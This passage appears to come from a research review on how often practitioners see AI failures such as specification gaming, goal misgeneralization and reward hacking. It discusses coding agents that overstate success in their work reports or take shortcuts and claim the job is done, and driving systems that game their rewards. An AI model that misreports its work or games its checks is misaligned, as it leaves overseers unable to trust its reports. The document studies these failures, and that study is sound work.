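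Records of agents' work confirm that the complaint has a basis. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts inaccurate claims from agents' reports into four categories, and 69.3 percent of the claims overstated success. Some of the other errors were trivial, as when an agent correctly created four files but reported 14 pending tasks instead of ten. The percentage covers only inaccurate claims, so it does not measure how often an agent's report is wrong.

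Controlled tests make the problem look rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests of 14 combinations of agent and model on small programs, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. Most combinations had no run, out of 12, in which they took the shortcut and reported the job as done. But by the formula for a clean record, 12 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 percent.

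The survey and the tests need not conflict. A developer who gives an agent 20 tasks a day and gets a false report on 2 percent of them will see about two false reports in a five-day week, and may reasonably call that "often". Real projects are also larger and messier than the test programs, so an agent has more parts to leave out.

### Absent, unnoticed or known by another name

None of these research teams set out to ask whether practitioners had found a system that had learned the wrong goal. The team that surveyed coding-agent users came closest to asking about gamed tests. Such failures may really be rare for some respondents. Many of the automotive engineers work on detectors that only label objects, and a detector has fewer ways to exploit a reward than an agent that can act on its surroundings.

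People who train systems with rewards know more about the problem. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports correspondence with researchers who had used reinforcement learning for driving. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the system behaved satisfactorily. Such a team may correct a gamed reward several times without recording it as a safety failure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) quotes a warning from Lin, a former lead of the team behind the Qwen language models, that reward hacking becomes much more dangerous once a model has meaningful access to tools. One person's warning shows that the term is in use among people who train models, but not how common the problem is.

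Elsewhere the vocabulary of AI safety is less familiar. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 58 percent did not know the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check themselves. Software engineers may well have seen specification gaming without having heard its name. Several of their own terms could cover one of the three failures:

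| What practitioners report | What it could be | What an interviewer would have to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| The system no longer matches its documented requirements | Emergent behavior from successive updates, or goal misgeneralization | Did anyone intend the change, and after which update did it appear? |
| The model is unreliable on the road | Goal misgeneralization | Do the errors occur at random, or whenever a particular cue is present? |
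| The agent says it has finished, but parts are missing | Specification gaming | Which checks did the work pass, and how did the agent get it through them? |
| Nobody can tell which part caused the failure | Emergent behavior from combined parts | Does each part still behave acceptably on its own? |

Some failures will also have gone unnoticed. An engineer who judges a system by its test score has no reason to report that it learned the wrong goal if that goal raises the score. Even if Gao and colleagues had asked all 16 interviewees about wrong learned goals and every one had denied seeing any, up to 17 percent of similar developers could still have seen one. That calculation assumes a random sample, but most of these studies recruited through professional networks or relied on volunteers.

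People can also be wrong about their own work. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and others, which Wu and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Survey answers can also become outdated, since tools change quickly. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports survey answers from the spring of 2019.

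Researchers could avoid the vocabulary problem by describing cases instead of using technical terms, as Gao and colleagues did in their survey. They could ask practitioners whether a component had ever passed every test by relying on something that only happened to accompany the right answer. They could then ask to see the test report and the repair record, so that the findings depend less on memory.
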